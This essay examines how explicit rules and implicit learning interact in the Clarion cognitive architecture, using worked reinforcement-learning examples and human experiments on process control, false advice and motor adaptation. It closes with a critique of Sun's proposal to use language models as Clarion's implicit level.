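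Imitation gives the same numbers here. With a target of 1 for green, the value of green rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the agent presses green 96 per cent of the time. An observer watching only the agent's behaviour could not tell which way it had learned.

### A false rule

Suppose the rule is "press red" instead. In guided practice, the agent presses red and gets no reward, so the error is 0 − 0 and the value of red stays at 0 no matter how many trials it runs. When the designer removes the rule, the agent presses each button a quarter of the time, as it did before. In imitation, the target for red is 1, so its value rises to 0.875, as green's did.

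| Rule | Route | Value of the prescribed button | Probability of pressing it without the rule | Average reward per press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Press green" (true) | Guided practice | 0.875 | 96% | 0.96 |
| "Press green" (true) | Imitation | 0.875 | 96% | 0.96 |
| "Press red" (false) | Guided practice | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| "Press red" (false) | Imitation | 0.875 | 96% | 0.01 |

An agent that learns a rule by imitation learns to do whatever the rule prescribes, so a false rule leaves it much worse off than if it had never had a rule. In guided practice, the agent also follows the rule, but it learns which of the resulting actions are rewarded.

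Guided practice can eliminate rules that earn no reward, but it cannot show the agent that an action it has not tried is better. The agent with the false rule has not learned that green works, because it never pressed green while following the rule. An agent can also absorb a mediocre rule. If blue brought a reward of 0.6 and the rule were "press blue", three trials would raise the value of blue to 0.525, and the agent would then press it by itself 82 per cent of the time, although green brings a larger reward.

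An agent that has imitated a false rule can recover if it then practises alone with real rewards. Each unrewarded press of red halves the value the agent assigns to red. The probability of choosing red falls from 96 per cent to 75 per cent after one such press, 50 per cent after two and 37 per cent after three. By then the agent is trying other buttons often enough to find green.

In a task with many steps, the damage can spread before the agent recovers. After imitation, the 0.875 for red reflects only the rule's recommendation, but Q-learning treats it as an estimate of future reward. If another action leads to the state where the agent can press red, and γ is 0.9, the update will treat that action as worth up to 0.9 × 0.875, or 0.79, and the error will spread to earlier steps. The rewards eventually correct all these values, but only if the agent returns to each step.

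### Where the reward comes from

The difference between the routes depends on the source of the reward as well as on the algorithm. Sun (2025) writes that top-down learning in Clarion relies on "reinforcement-based fine-tuning where the top level provides 'reinforcement'". If this means that the agent is rewarded for following the rule, then pressing red gives a reward of 1 whenever the rule is "press red". The value of red then rises to 0.875 after three trials, as it does in imitation, even though the algorithm is Q-learning.

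The same paper says that regular reinforcement learning in Clarion gets its reward from the satisfaction of the agent's drives, such as hunger. Following a false rule about where to find food would earn no such reward. An agent that was also rewarded for obeying rules would have to balance the two rewards. A large reward for obedience would speed up the learning of good rules but make bad ones harder to unlearn.

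Explicit knowledge can also help without prescribing an action. *A Model of Knowledge-Based Skill Acquisition* proposes that stated knowledge lets learners detect and correct their errors, and presents a model that learns skills in three domains using abstract principles, facts and messages from a tutor. Knowing that a mine destroys the submarine isn't enough to tell a learner which way to turn, but it lets them recognise a bad turn before the explosion. In reinforcement learning, this would amount to an early penalty, so the learner would not have to wait for a result at the end of the run. A false principle would also do harm, by marking good actions as mistakes.

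### How control passes to the bottom level

So far the designer has removed the rule by hand. Clarion can instead shift control gradually, by selecting a level at random according to the success rates. With only fixed rules at the top level, and both levels counting equally, the formula that Wilson and colleagues give for the probability of using the bottom level becomes

P(bottom) = success rate of bottom / (success rate of bottom + success rate of rules)

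At the start of the button task, the true rule always succeeds and the bottom level succeeds a quarter of the time, so the bottom level makes 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent, of the decisions. After three guided trials its success rate is 0.96, and its share rises to 0.96/1.96, or 49 per cent. Further practice would raise the share only to 50 per cent, because the rule still always succeeds. The bottom level would take over completely only if Clarion selected it by another criterion, such as speed. The metacognitive subsystem can make that selection.

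With the false rule, the formula helps the agent. Once the rule's record shows no successes, the bottom level makes every decision, and the agent soon finds green.

The outcome can be very different if Clarion combines the two levels in a weighted sum. With Slusarz and Sun's settings (weights of 0.2 for the top level and 0.8 for the bottom level, and a temperature of 0.01), the false rule gives red a combined value of 0.2, while the other buttons have 0. The agent would then press another button about six times in a billion. Rule extraction and refinement would correct a rule this bad if Clarion had learned it itself, but Wilson and colleagues apply the statistics behind those processes to extracted and independently learned rules, not to fixed ones.

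In practice, the starting values may rescue the agent. In a Clarion network with tiny random weights, the internal sums start close to 0. The network's formula converts a sum of 0 into an output of 0.5, so every button starts with a value of about 0.5. If learning halves the value of red after each failure, as before, and leaves the others unchanged, red falls to 0.125 after two presses. Its combined value is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for each of the others, so the agent abandons the rule.

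The same starting values make the agent slower to absorb a true rule. Three presses of green would raise its value from 0.5 to about 0.94. But without the rule, and at the earlier temperature of 0.2, the agent would press green only 75 per cent of the time, because the buttons it has never tried would still be at 0.5. It would have to press some of them and get less reward than expected before it settled on green.

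### Older accounts of how instructions become skill

In 1967, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner gave the best-known top-down account of skill, which has three stages. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what to do, often in words. In the associative stage, errors become rarer and the separate movements start to merge. In the autonomous stage, the skill is fast and needs little attention. The stages describe how performance changes, but not how the learner stores the knowledge or what process leads from one stage to the next. They also do not explain how a skill learned without prior instruction could give rise to a rule. The account has trouble with the Dvorak typists, who had just learned a layout they could not fully recall.

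In the early 1980s, John Anderson proposed a process he called knowledge compilation, which became part of his architecture ACT-R. ACT-R stores facts in declarative memory and condition–action rules in procedural memory. A beginning typist knows the fact "Shift makes a capital" and has some very general rules, such as "to do something unfamiliar, recall an instruction for it" and "if you have recalled an instruction, carry it out". To type a capital, the typist applies the first rule, waits to recall the fact, then applies the second. Compilation merges these steps into one specific rule, "to type a capital, press Shift". The fact remains in memory, but the typist no longer has to retrieve it.

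In later versions of ACT-R, a compiled rule usually takes over only after repeated practice. It starts with a low utility, which is an estimate of how useful the rule is. The utility rises as the model repeats the same steps and creates the same rule again, so practice changes both the set of rules and their utilities.

Sun and colleagues, comparing Clarion with its rivals, state that ACT-R does not directly capture bottom-up learning. ACT-R's procedures can still add facts to declarative memory. For example, a model that adds 3 and 4 by counting can store "3 + 4 = 7" and recall it next time. But it stores the answer, not a description of how to count. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* also treats bottom-up learning as the fundamental difference between Clarion and ACT-R.

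It is less clear whether compilation makes knowledge implicit. Sun and colleagues liken ACT-R's rules to the rules at Clarion's top level, which would mean that compilation turns one kind of explicit knowledge into another. Users of ACT-R generally assume that people cannot inspect their own procedural rules, which would make the rules implicit. Both architectures write their rules in readable symbols, so reading the code cannot settle the disagreement, which is about what a person with such a rule could report.

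Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created at Carnegie Mellon University, traditionally learned by chunking. When Soar cannot determine its next step, it sets up a smaller problem and solves it. Chunking then records the conditions that mattered and the answer as a new rule. (A "chunk" in Soar is a learned rule, whereas in Clarion it is a node that stands for a concept.) The next time those conditions arise, Soar gets the answer in one step. Its permanent knowledge traditionally consisted entirely of rules, and practice added more. Sun and colleagues point out that Soar does not distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge, so it has neither top-down nor bottom-up learning in Sun's sense. Chunking does reproduce one effect of top-down learning by replacing slow deliberation with a fast response.

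In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich separates programs that only become more efficient from programs whose knowledge changes. Compilation and chunking largely fall in the first group when they save the system from repeating reasoning it could already do. Guided practice adds knowledge, because the agent did not know what pressing green would earn until it pressed it. Direct imitation, like compilation, adds nothing that was not in the rule, and both carry over the rule's errors. If a beginner's manual wrongly gives Control as the key for capitals, compilation will produce a rule for pressing Control, and only later experience of the results can lower that rule's utility. Soar's designers eventually added reinforcement learning, which adjusts preferences among possible actions according to rewards.

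### The Tower of Hanoi

If people learn both top-down and bottom-up, it should be possible to tell which way a person has used. Sun and a colleague, Xi Zhang, tried this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 3 moves for two discs, 7 for three, 15 for four and 31 for five.

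An efficient strategy is recursive, meaning that it solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it. To move four discs, a person moves the top three to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, then moves the three onto it. Each transfer of three discs breaks down in the same way into transfers of two. Someone who plans like this has the most to work out before the first move and before the ninth, just after the largest disc has moved, and should pause longest at those points. Response times for individual moves can therefore give some indication of explicit planning.

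*Top-Down versus Bottom-Up Learning in Skill Acquisition* (Sun and Zhang, 2002) compared Clarion's response times with people's, move by move, for puzzles of two to five discs. One group of people put their thinking into words as they worked. Sun's slides cite a 1962 experiment by Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith as the source of the human data on this puzzle. In a longer account published in 2004, Sun and Zhang reported that either direction of learning could reproduce the human data, but judged that top-down learning better explained the data then available.

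That judgement is reasonable, since people receive the rules of the puzzle in words before they start, and asking them to verbalise probably encourages explicit planning. But it rests on knowledge of the task rather than on a better fit. The result also weakens the earlier minefield evidence for bottom-up learning. If top-down and bottom-up models can both match the Tower of Hanoi data, then a bottom-up model that closely matches human learning curves in the minefield does not rule out top-down learning there.

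Top-down and bottom-up learning are hard to tell apart afterwards because both can leave a player with a rule and an automatic routine. One player may start with the recursive strategy and practise until the moves become automatic, while another finds good moves by trial and error and then works out the strategy behind them. Both end up making the same moves, and may well pause at the same points. As in the minefield task, a record of what each player could explain before their moves improved would be better evidence of which way they learned.

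A false instruction would only partly distinguish top-down from bottom-up learning, as the button example shows. A player who keeps making a mistake that the instruction prescribed, even after the mistake stops earning rewards and without recalling the instruction, has probably absorbed the instruction top-down by something like imitation. But a player who doesn't make the mistake could have either ignored the instruction and learned bottom-up, or followed it in guided practice and absorbed only the parts that worked.

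A single player may also learn in both directions. *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi* (Ruiz and Newell, 1989) describes how people start with guided trial and error and often end up with the recursive strategy. The paper's Soar model changes strategy when it detects that some of the discs form a smaller tower. A person who learns the puzzle this way starts with explicit rules about which moves are legal, gains experience, arrives at an explicit strategy, and can then practise that strategy until it needs no thought. Clarion allows for this sequence too. When the top level extracts a rule from practice, the rule immediately begins to influence the agent's choices, and the bottom level learns from the results. A rule learned bottom-up can therefore become the starting point for top-down learning.

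## When explicit rules help learning and when they harm it

An agent that has both a rule and a practised routine for the same task can use either. Sun's group calls it synergy when the two levels together perform better than either would alone. Interference is the opposite case, in which one level would do better alone. In the 1996 experiments, Clarion showed synergy in the small maze and often interference in the larger one.

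To demonstrate synergy, researchers must measure performance with the rules alone, with the practised skill alone, and with both together. They can get the first two measurements from a model by switching off one level at a time, but they can't do this with a person. Psychologists instead give people extra explicit knowledge, or explicit knowledge that conflicts with what practice teaches, and measure whether performance rises or falls. A rise shows that the explicit knowledge helped, but not that the combination is better than the explicit knowledge alone.

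### Running a sugar factory

Much of the evidence comes from process-control tasks, in which a person adjusts an input to keep an output on target without knowing the equation that connects them. *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* describes the original version, in which the person sets the number of workers in a simulated sugar factory and aims to produce 9,000 tons. Any output within 1,000 tons of the target counts as correct, and there is no time limit.

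In 1989, Stanley and colleagues used a factory task of this kind and a second version with a simulated "person". Participants chose how to behave towards this person on a 12-level scale from "very rude" to "loving", and tried to keep the person's own behaviour at "very friendly". According to Slusarz and Sun, the same hidden equation governed both versions:

P = 2W − P₁ + N

Here P is the new output, W is the participant's input and P₁ is the previous output, each on a scale of 12 levels. The noise N is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1.

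The task is hard because each output depends partly on the previous one, so a steady input can make the output swing back and forth. If the factory is at level 4 and the participant sets the workforce to 6, the next output (without noise) will be 2 × 6 − 4 = 8. If the participant leaves the workforce at 6, the output will then be 2 × 6 − 8 = 4, then 8 again.

Everyone practised for 200 trials. The control group had no help, and a second group had to put their thinking into words after every 10 trials. A third group saw 12 correct input-output pairs. The fourth was given a simple rule, to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. Slusarz and Sun later simulated all four groups with Clarion. The table gives the average number of on-target responses per 10 trials.

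| Group | Factory, people | Factory, Clarion | Person, people | Person, Clarion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Verbalisation | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Memorised examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

The other three groups all did significantly better than the controls. Someone choosing inputs at random would be on target a little more than once in 10 trials, so the controls in the factory task had not learned much.

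If we ignore the noise and set P equal to the target, the equation gives W = (target + P₁)/2, which is the simple rule's halfway point. When that point falls between two levels, the participant has to round it, and the noise then pushes the output off target a third of the time. A person who applied the rule on every trial would still score about 8.3 out of 10. The participants who were given the rule scored 4.00 in the factory task, so they can't have followed it consistently. They may have lost faith in it, since the rule misses about one trial in six even when used perfectly, and nothing shows participants that noise is to blame.

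Stanley's team also passed the verbalisers' advice on to new participants. The advice helped them only if it came at least four blocks of 10 trials after the verbaliser's own performance had improved. This is better evidence for bottom-up learning than the scores are, because the skill came before the explicit knowledge that others could use.

### What the simulation supports

Slusarz and Sun changed very little in Clarion from one group to the next. To represent verbalisation, they raised the threshold for deleting rules from 0.15 to 0.35, so that the model deleted weak rules sooner and tried others. For the two instructed groups, they put the 12 examples or the simple rule into the top level before practice began. In the person task, they also gave the model 10 blocks of earlier training to represent what people already know about dealing with others.

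Six of the eight simulated scores are within half a point of the human ones. The largest gap is for the simple rule in the person task, where Clarion scored 5.07 and people 5.91. In that task Clarion also did better with examples than with the rule, while people did better with the rule. As in the minefield simulations, the theory explains why verbalisation should change a threshold but not by how much.

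Slusarz and Sun describe the results as synergy, which is defined by comparison with each level alone. However, they compared the instructed versions of Clarion with a control version that also had two levels. In the factory task, the simple rule alone, applied on every trial, would score about 8.3, whereas Clarion scored 4.07 with that rule and a network. By this standard, the network reduced performance. The results do support the weaker claim that a system with two levels performs better when its explicit knowledge is better.

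The simulation's results also don't show whether people extract rules from practice. Clarion's top level worked through a list of possible formulas, beginning with the simplest type, P = aW + b, where a and b are small whole numbers. When it had deleted every formula of one type, it moved on to the next. The designers had supplied fewer than 40 formulas, including P = 2W − P₁, the true equation without its noise. Clarion judged each formula by whether it led to an on-target output and didn't consult the network's Q-values, so this was independent rule learning rather than rule extraction and refinement.

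*The Interaction of the Explicit and the Implicit in Skill Learning* (Sun, Slusarz and Terry, 2005) again argues for a bottom-up approach, at greater length. A later paper from the same group, *The interaction of implicit learning, explicit hypothesis testing learning...*, treats hypothesis testing and extraction as separate modes of learning. If they are separate, the factory simulation is evidence about how a good rule affects performance, regardless of which mode produced the rule.

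### Telling people to look for a rule

Berry and Broadbent (1988), in *Interactive tasks and the implicit–explicit distinction*, tested whether telling learners to look for the rule helps them, using two simpler versions of the person task. In the obvious version, the person's behaviour was usually two levels below the participant's latest input, so P = W − 2 + N. In the delayed version, it was usually two levels below the input before that, so P = W₁ − 2 + N.

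Each version had a control group and an experimental group of 12 people, who completed three sets of 20 trials. After the first set, the researchers told the experimental groups to search for the rule. These groups then did better than the controls in the obvious version but worse in the delayed version. After the second set, the researchers told them which input mattered, and both experimental groups did better than their controls.

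An example suggests why searching can backfire. Suppose the target is level 9, and a participant tests the person's reactions by alternating between inputs of 11 and 6. Without noise, the person would reply as follows.

| Trial | Input | Reply, obvious version | Reply, delayed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | (depends on earlier input) |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

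In the delayed version, the warm replies appear right after the cool inputs. A participant who assumes that each reply answers the latest input would conclude that this person likes to be treated coldly, when the opposite is true. Experimenting also takes the output off target on half the trials. A participant who repeated 11 without trying to understand the person would be on target every time in the obvious version, and from the second trial in the delayed one.

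Berry and Broadbent concluded that the salience of the relationship (how readily people notice it) is a crucial factor. Telling people which input mattered pointed them to the right evidence without giving them the rule.

The instruction to search may also change what people learn. In a thesis at the University of Durham, Geddes (1997) gave people different goals in the computer-person task. Those who set out to find a pattern learned explicit rules, while those who set out to control the person learned instances, meaning particular situations and what worked in them. Searching for a rule may replace a useful kind of learning rather than add to it. This would explain why a failed search does harm, because the learner ends up with no rule and fewer remembered successes.

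Clarion only weakly reproduced the effects of searching. When Slusarz and Sun raised the threshold for deleting rules from 0.1 to 0.5 and weighted the two levels equally, the model's scores moved slightly in the right direction in both versions, whereas the differences between the human groups were statistically significant. The simulation was more successful with the second instruction. When Slusarz and Sun limited the list of formulas to those containing the relevant input, Clarion improved significantly in both versions, as people had.

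### Gaining both kinds of knowledge at once

People who follow a rule may gain implicit knowledge at the same time. Willingham and Goedert-Eschmann (1999), in *The Relation Between Implicit and Explicit Learning*, tested a model in which explicit knowledge guides a person's movements and the implicit system learns from those movements. This closely resembles guided practice in Clarion.

Some participants learned a sequence of movements explicitly, and others learned it implicitly. In a later test, most of the stimuli were random and the sequence appeared only occasionally, so it was not obvious to participants that they could use any explicit knowledge of it. The explicit learners still showed as much knowledge of the sequence as the implicit learners. The researchers inferred that the explicit learners had acquired implicit knowledge in parallel.

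The inference depends on the explicit learners not having recognised the sequence when it appeared. The design made recognition less likely but could not rule it out. The inference also conflicted with brain-imaging studies of the time, which suggested that learning is either implicit or explicit but not both. If the inference is right, learners given instructions can start learning implicitly before they finish an explicit stage. Practice under a bad rule would then also train the implicit level, and the effect of that training would depend on how the two levels interact.

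### False advice

In the earlier example with four buttons, guided practice under a false rule did no lasting damage, because the agent learned that the red button gave no reward. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose between options that were rewarded with different probabilities, and falsely told them that a particular option was the best or the worst. Unlike the agent, people kept following the advice despite experience to the contrary.

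Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, the brain's reward-learning system learns the true values, but the advice overrides them when the person chooses. In the second, the advice distorts the learning itself. The model that best fitted people's choices supported the second explanation, a confirmation bias in which people give more weight to outcomes that agree with the advice and less to those that contradict it.

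The effect of such a bias can be large. Suppose the recommended option pays off 30 per cent of the time, and a pay-off is worth 1. An unbiased Q-value would settle at about 0.30. If each success moves the Q-value twice as far as it should and each failure half as far, the estimate settles where the two pushes balance:

0.3 × 2 × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × ½ × Q

The solution is Q = 0.63, more than twice the true value. If the factor were 2.5 instead of 2, Q would settle at 0.73, and the person would come to prefer this option to one that really paid off 70 per cent of the time.

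Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, replicated the behaviour but explained it differently. Their participants saw pairs of Japanese characters and learned by trial and error which one in each pair was more often correct. The instructions included this advice about the worse character in one pair: "This symbol has the best chance of being correct." Over 240 training trials, the 103 people in the analysis chose the better character in that pair less than half the time. They did much better on an equally difficult pair without advice. They moved away from the advice slowly as training went on. In a test afterwards, they preferred the recommended character to another that had been correct equally often, by odds of nearly five to one.

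Tardiff and colleagues compared several models of these choices. The best one added a fixed bonus to the recommended character's Q-value at the moment of choice and left learning undistorted. Clarion's weighted sum works the same way. With the weights from the submarine example, a rule adds 0.25 to the Q-value of the action it prescribes. If the two characters pay off 30 and 70 per cent of the time and the advice recommends the worse one, this bonus raises its value to 0.55, and a learner with enough practice will still choose the better one. A bonus of 0.5 would raise it to 0.80, and the learner would keep choosing the worse one even after long practice.

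The disagreement matters when someone withdraws the advice. If the advice only added a bonus, the implicit level would still hold accurate values, and the person could use them at once. If it distorted learning, those values would be wrong and would take further practice to correct. In Clarion's terms, the advice would affect activation in the first case and learning in the second. Choices alone are weak evidence for distinguishing the two, since both produce a lasting preference for the recommended option. Telling people the truth about the advice just before the final test would help show whether the preference disappears.

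Accurate advice can also change how people learn from results. *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning* (2011) reports that telling people the true odds improved their choices but reduced the brain's response to feedback. This reduced response is efficient as long as the odds stay the same, but if they changed, a person paying less attention to feedback might be slow to notice.

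### A correct strategy that stops working

Explicit knowledge can also worsen performance even when it is true. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), Mazzoni and Krakauer had people move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets spaced 45° apart in a circle. They then rotated the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise, so a movement aimed at one target went to its neighbour. After two misses, the researchers explained the rotation and told participants to aim at the next target clockwise.

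The strategy worked immediately, and errors fell almost to zero. But as participants kept using it, the cursor began to miss the real target and drift towards the one they were aiming at. They told the researchers they were frustrated to be getting worse, and none of them understood why.

Mazzoni and Krakauer propose that the motor system predicts where the cursor will go and learns from any difference between that prediction and the result. When a participant aims at the neighbouring target, the motor system predicts that the cursor will go there. The cursor goes to the real target instead, as the participant intended, but the motor system registers a 45° error and gradually corrects for it. Once it has corrected for 20° of the rotation, a participant who still aims 45° to the side will miss the real target by 20°.

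Further tests supported this account. Participants told to stop using the strategy and aim directly at the target missed by 19° on average instead of 45°, so they had already partly adapted. After the researchers removed the rotation, participants kept missing in the opposite direction. Aiming at the neighbouring target without rotation produced no such after-effect, so the strategy alone did not cause it. A second group, which faced the rotation without a strategy, adapted at about the same rate at first.

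The drift has held up in later work, but the claim that using a strategy does not affect implicit learning has held up less well. In *An Implicit Plan Still Overrides an Explicit Strategy During Visuomotor Adaptation*, Voets, Panouilleres and colleagues (2020) found that the implicit plan still overrode the explicit strategy after repeated magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. But *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* (2022) describes an experiment by Benson and colleagues in which using a strategy reduced implicit learning. Even in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment, the group with the strategy adapted less overall than the group without it.

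Clarion would probably not show this drift, because both of its levels learn from the same reward. An action that missed the target would lose value at the bottom level, which would push the agent back towards accurate movements. In the human experiment, the implicit system was correcting a difference unrelated to the goal. Two levels that share a task can therefore still interfere with each other if they treat different outcomes as errors.

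Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, tested whether implicit adaptation would replace explicit aiming over five consecutive days of practice. Implicit adaptation levelled off, and people still needed to aim explicitly. In top-down learning, assimilation may therefore remain incomplete for some tasks, however long the learner practises.

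### What makes a rule useful

A rule is most likely to help when it is true, simple enough to apply in the time available, and open to correction by experience. The factory's halfway rule met the first two conditions and raised scores even though people used it inconsistently. In the delayed task, telling people to search for a rule did harm because it encouraged them to form false rules.

Explicit rules are harder to use when a task demands quick responses. In one of the cursor-rotation experiments in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* (2022), the researchers strictly limited how long participants had to prepare each movement, in order to suppress explicit strategy. Even a correct rule is of little use under such a limit unless practice has already turned it into implicit knowledge. Lack of time may also explain why the people who talked most while steering through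 the minefield did poorly, although they also had less practice. It cannot explain why Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants got worse, because that experiment put no limit on reaction time.

Those participants had no chance to revise the strategy. Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, reproduced the drift and then extended the practice. People eventually changed their strategy to offset the growing errors. They didn't need to understand the cause, because they could see how far they had missed and aim a little less to the side. Clarion corrects the rules it extracts in a comparable way, but it doesn't correct its fixed rules, so a false fixed rule can keep influencing decisions after evidence contradicts it.

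## The argument for using a language model as the implicit level

In Clarion's simulations, the bottom level was a small network that learned a single task. Sun regards this as one of the architecture's main shortcomings. People bring a vast store of intuition to every new task, and a three-layer network cannot hold anything comparable. Clarion also had no command of ordinary language. Language models offer both the intuition and the command of language, and in January 2024 Sun argued that they should take over the bottom level. He considered smaller roles for them, such as describing a scene or turning Clarion's decisions into sentences, but preferred to have separate language models handle all the different implicit processes.

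His case that the combination would learn continuously has four steps, although he does not number them:

1. Language models capture implicit processes, mainly intuition and instinct.
2. Prompts to the model and outputs from it can play the part of top-down and bottom-up activation.
3. Top-down learning, bottom-up learning and reinforcement learning all apply to language models.
4. Together they produce continuous, real-time learning, as in the original Clarion.

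He defends the first two at length, while the last two share a single sentence.

### Intuition and instinct

Sun uses "intuition" to mean understanding that comes without explicit reasoning, and "instinct" to mean a fairly fixed response to a situation, also made without explicit reasoning. Instincts in this sense can be learned, as when a practised typist reaches for the Shift key. Clarion places intuition at the bottom level of the non-action-centered subsystem and instinct at the bottom level of the action-centered one.

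Sun's main reason for the first premise is that people and language models acquire their knowledge in similar ways. People form intuitions by picking up statistical patterns from repeated experience, patterns they may never notice. Training likewise fits a language model's weights to the patterns in an enormous amount of text. Although a single sentence captures little of anyone's intuition about how a dropped glass behaves, a vast number of sentences by different people may capture much of it. The trained network can then extend the pattern to cases nobody wrote about. Sun also sees a similarity between how people voice hunches and how language models generate text. A person often starts the sentence without knowing how it will end, and a model produces one token at a time without examining every alternative.

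Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, also cites experiments in which models and people gave similar answers. Dasgupta and colleagues found that a language model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. In a test by Trott and colleagues, a model correctly predicted what someone with a false belief would do 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Marjieh and colleagues had a model trained only on text judge how similar colours were, and its judgements correlated with people's at between 0.6 and 0.9. The shared bias towards believable conclusions is the strongest evidence of these, because a program that applied logical rules would not have it. However, different processes can produce matching results, as with the learning curves in the minefield.

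Some philosophers object that a system could behave as if it had intuitions without having any. Sun answers by discussing John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Sun argues that the man would be far too slow to pass for a Chinese speaker, so the thought experiment is not an example of convincing behaviour without understanding. Searle was making a point of principle, which the man's speed does not affect. But Clarion does not depend on who is right, since its bottom level requires only implicit knowledge, not understanding in Searle's sense.

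It is less clear that a language model's knowledge is implicit. Nobody can read its knowledge off its weights, just as nobody could with Clarion's small networks. Yet if a user asks how to type a capital letter, the model outputs the rule. In Sun's scheme, the rule becomes explicit when this output reaches the top level, so "implicit" describes how the model stores its knowledge, not what it can output. This usage is workable, but it makes the model a poor match for the typists who could place only 15 letters on a blank keyboard and could not recall the other 11 by asking themselves.

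### Models that write out their reasoning

The strongest objection to the first premise is that language models now do much explicit reasoning themselves. In January 2024, Sun accepted that they had a limited ability to handle symbols and structure. Human intuition has a similar limited ability, so he saw no need to credit the models with anything beyond implicit processes. That argument stopped holding when developers began to use reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such models are very good at complex mathematics.

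Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning produces a hierarchy in the model's reasoning, which they compare to the separation in human thought between planning a strategy and carrying out the steps. In the version published in 2026, they report that the gains at a later stage of training come from better planning. Their training algorithm, which concentrates on the tokens that express a plan, did significantly better than strong alternatives. This hierarchy differs from Clarion's two levels because both planning and execution appear in the model's text. But the model does learn explicit planning, which is one of the jobs that Sun gives to the top level.

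Sun addressed the objection in September 2025, using DeepSeek R1 as one of his examples. He pointed out that people can train their intuition to do logic and mathematics. An experienced mathematician may see what a hypothesis implies before analysing it, and a chess master may see a good move before working through the alternatives. Good performance at reasoning therefore doesn't prove that a system reasons explicitly.

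This is correct about performance. But the mathematician in the example has the answer before the steps, whereas a reasoning model writes the steps first. If changing or deleting the steps changes the answer, then they help produce it, and they are explicit by any ordinary definition because people can read them and the model applies them. The model also rereads its own text, much as a person relies on working memory, and needing working memory is one of the standard marks of System 2. Sun's account of earlier models leads to the same conclusion. In January 2024 he described chain-of-thought prompts, which get a model to reason step by step, as explicit processes guiding implicit ones. By that description, a model that now supplies this guidance for itself must be carrying out both kinds of process.

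Sun could reply by counting the weights as implicit and written text as explicit, whichever program wrote it. The premise would still hold for the weights, but the language model's text would then be part of the top level, and a separate symbolic program would be less necessary.

Sun has already given a different reply in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*. He concedes that larger models may eventually capture all symbolic processing, but he would still keep symbolic processes in a separate system because people can inspect, control and explain such a system more easily, and it can change how it reasons without extensive retraining. These are good reasons to build a separate rule store, but they do not show that the language model is merely intuitive. Sun's other premises do not require it to be, since a model that does some explicit reasoning could still work beneath a rule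 store and learn from it.

### Prompts in place of activation

In the new version of Clarion, the two levels exchange prompts and answers in ordinary language. Sun chose ordinary language because it is the natural medium for a language model and the top level can use it too. He compares the exchange to an inner dialogue in which the explicit mind repeatedly questions the implicit one.

In Sun's example, someone asks an agent for a knife in an unfamiliar house. The agent has no rule about knives in this house, so the top level of its action-centered subsystem prompts the language model below it for an action. The recommended action is to think first, so the agent passes the goal and the situation to the non-action-centered subsystem, which prompts its own language model and gets the answer "try the kitchen of the house". The agent goes to the kitchen, repeats the process to narrow down where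 a knife might be, and brings one back. The language model had already learned in training that knives are usually in kitchens, which Clarion's old network would have had to learn by trial and error.

The top level can also check an answer, correct it or replace it with its own. Sun's evidence that explicit guidance improves a model's answers includes a puzzle about planting four trees at equal distances from one another. On flat ground, this is possible for at most three trees. A language model failed the puzzle even with the hint to assume three dimensions. When the prompt added that the task had a simple solution and asked for fewer than 30 words, the model correctly placed the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron, which is possible if one tree is on a mound. Sun thinks this arguably shows the importance of symbolic processes in guiding language models. But the added words contain no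 geometry, and one failure followed by one success may be partly luck, since language models usually choose words with some randomness.

Prompts and outputs are a fair substitute for activation, but counting them as learning is a problem. The 2025 specification lists two forms of top-down learning: fine-tuning the model by reinforcement learning and "in-context learning via prompts". In-context learning does not amount to assimilation, because the model may stop following an instruction as soon as someone deletes it from the context.

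### From activation to learning

Sun supports the third and fourth premises with one sentence in his January 2024 paper. He writes that top-down, bottom-up and reinforcement learning all apply to language models and "together lead to continuous, real-time learning as in the original Clarion". He cites his 2016 book, which describes Clarion with small networks. The paper contains no learning algorithm for the new version and no experiment.

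The 2025 paper goes further and gives what Sun calls a brief, partial specification. In the action-centered subsystem, the language model would learn from rewards "on the fly" and from replays of stored episodes. Top-down learning would fine-tune it by reinforcement learning guided by the rules. In the non-action-centered subsystem, top-down learning would be supervised. This is a form of direct imitation, so the model might absorb false statements as readily as true ones. For bottom-up learning, Clarion would get rules either from an algorithm like RER or by prompting the model to write them, and in both cases would refine them with a simplified version of RER's procedure.

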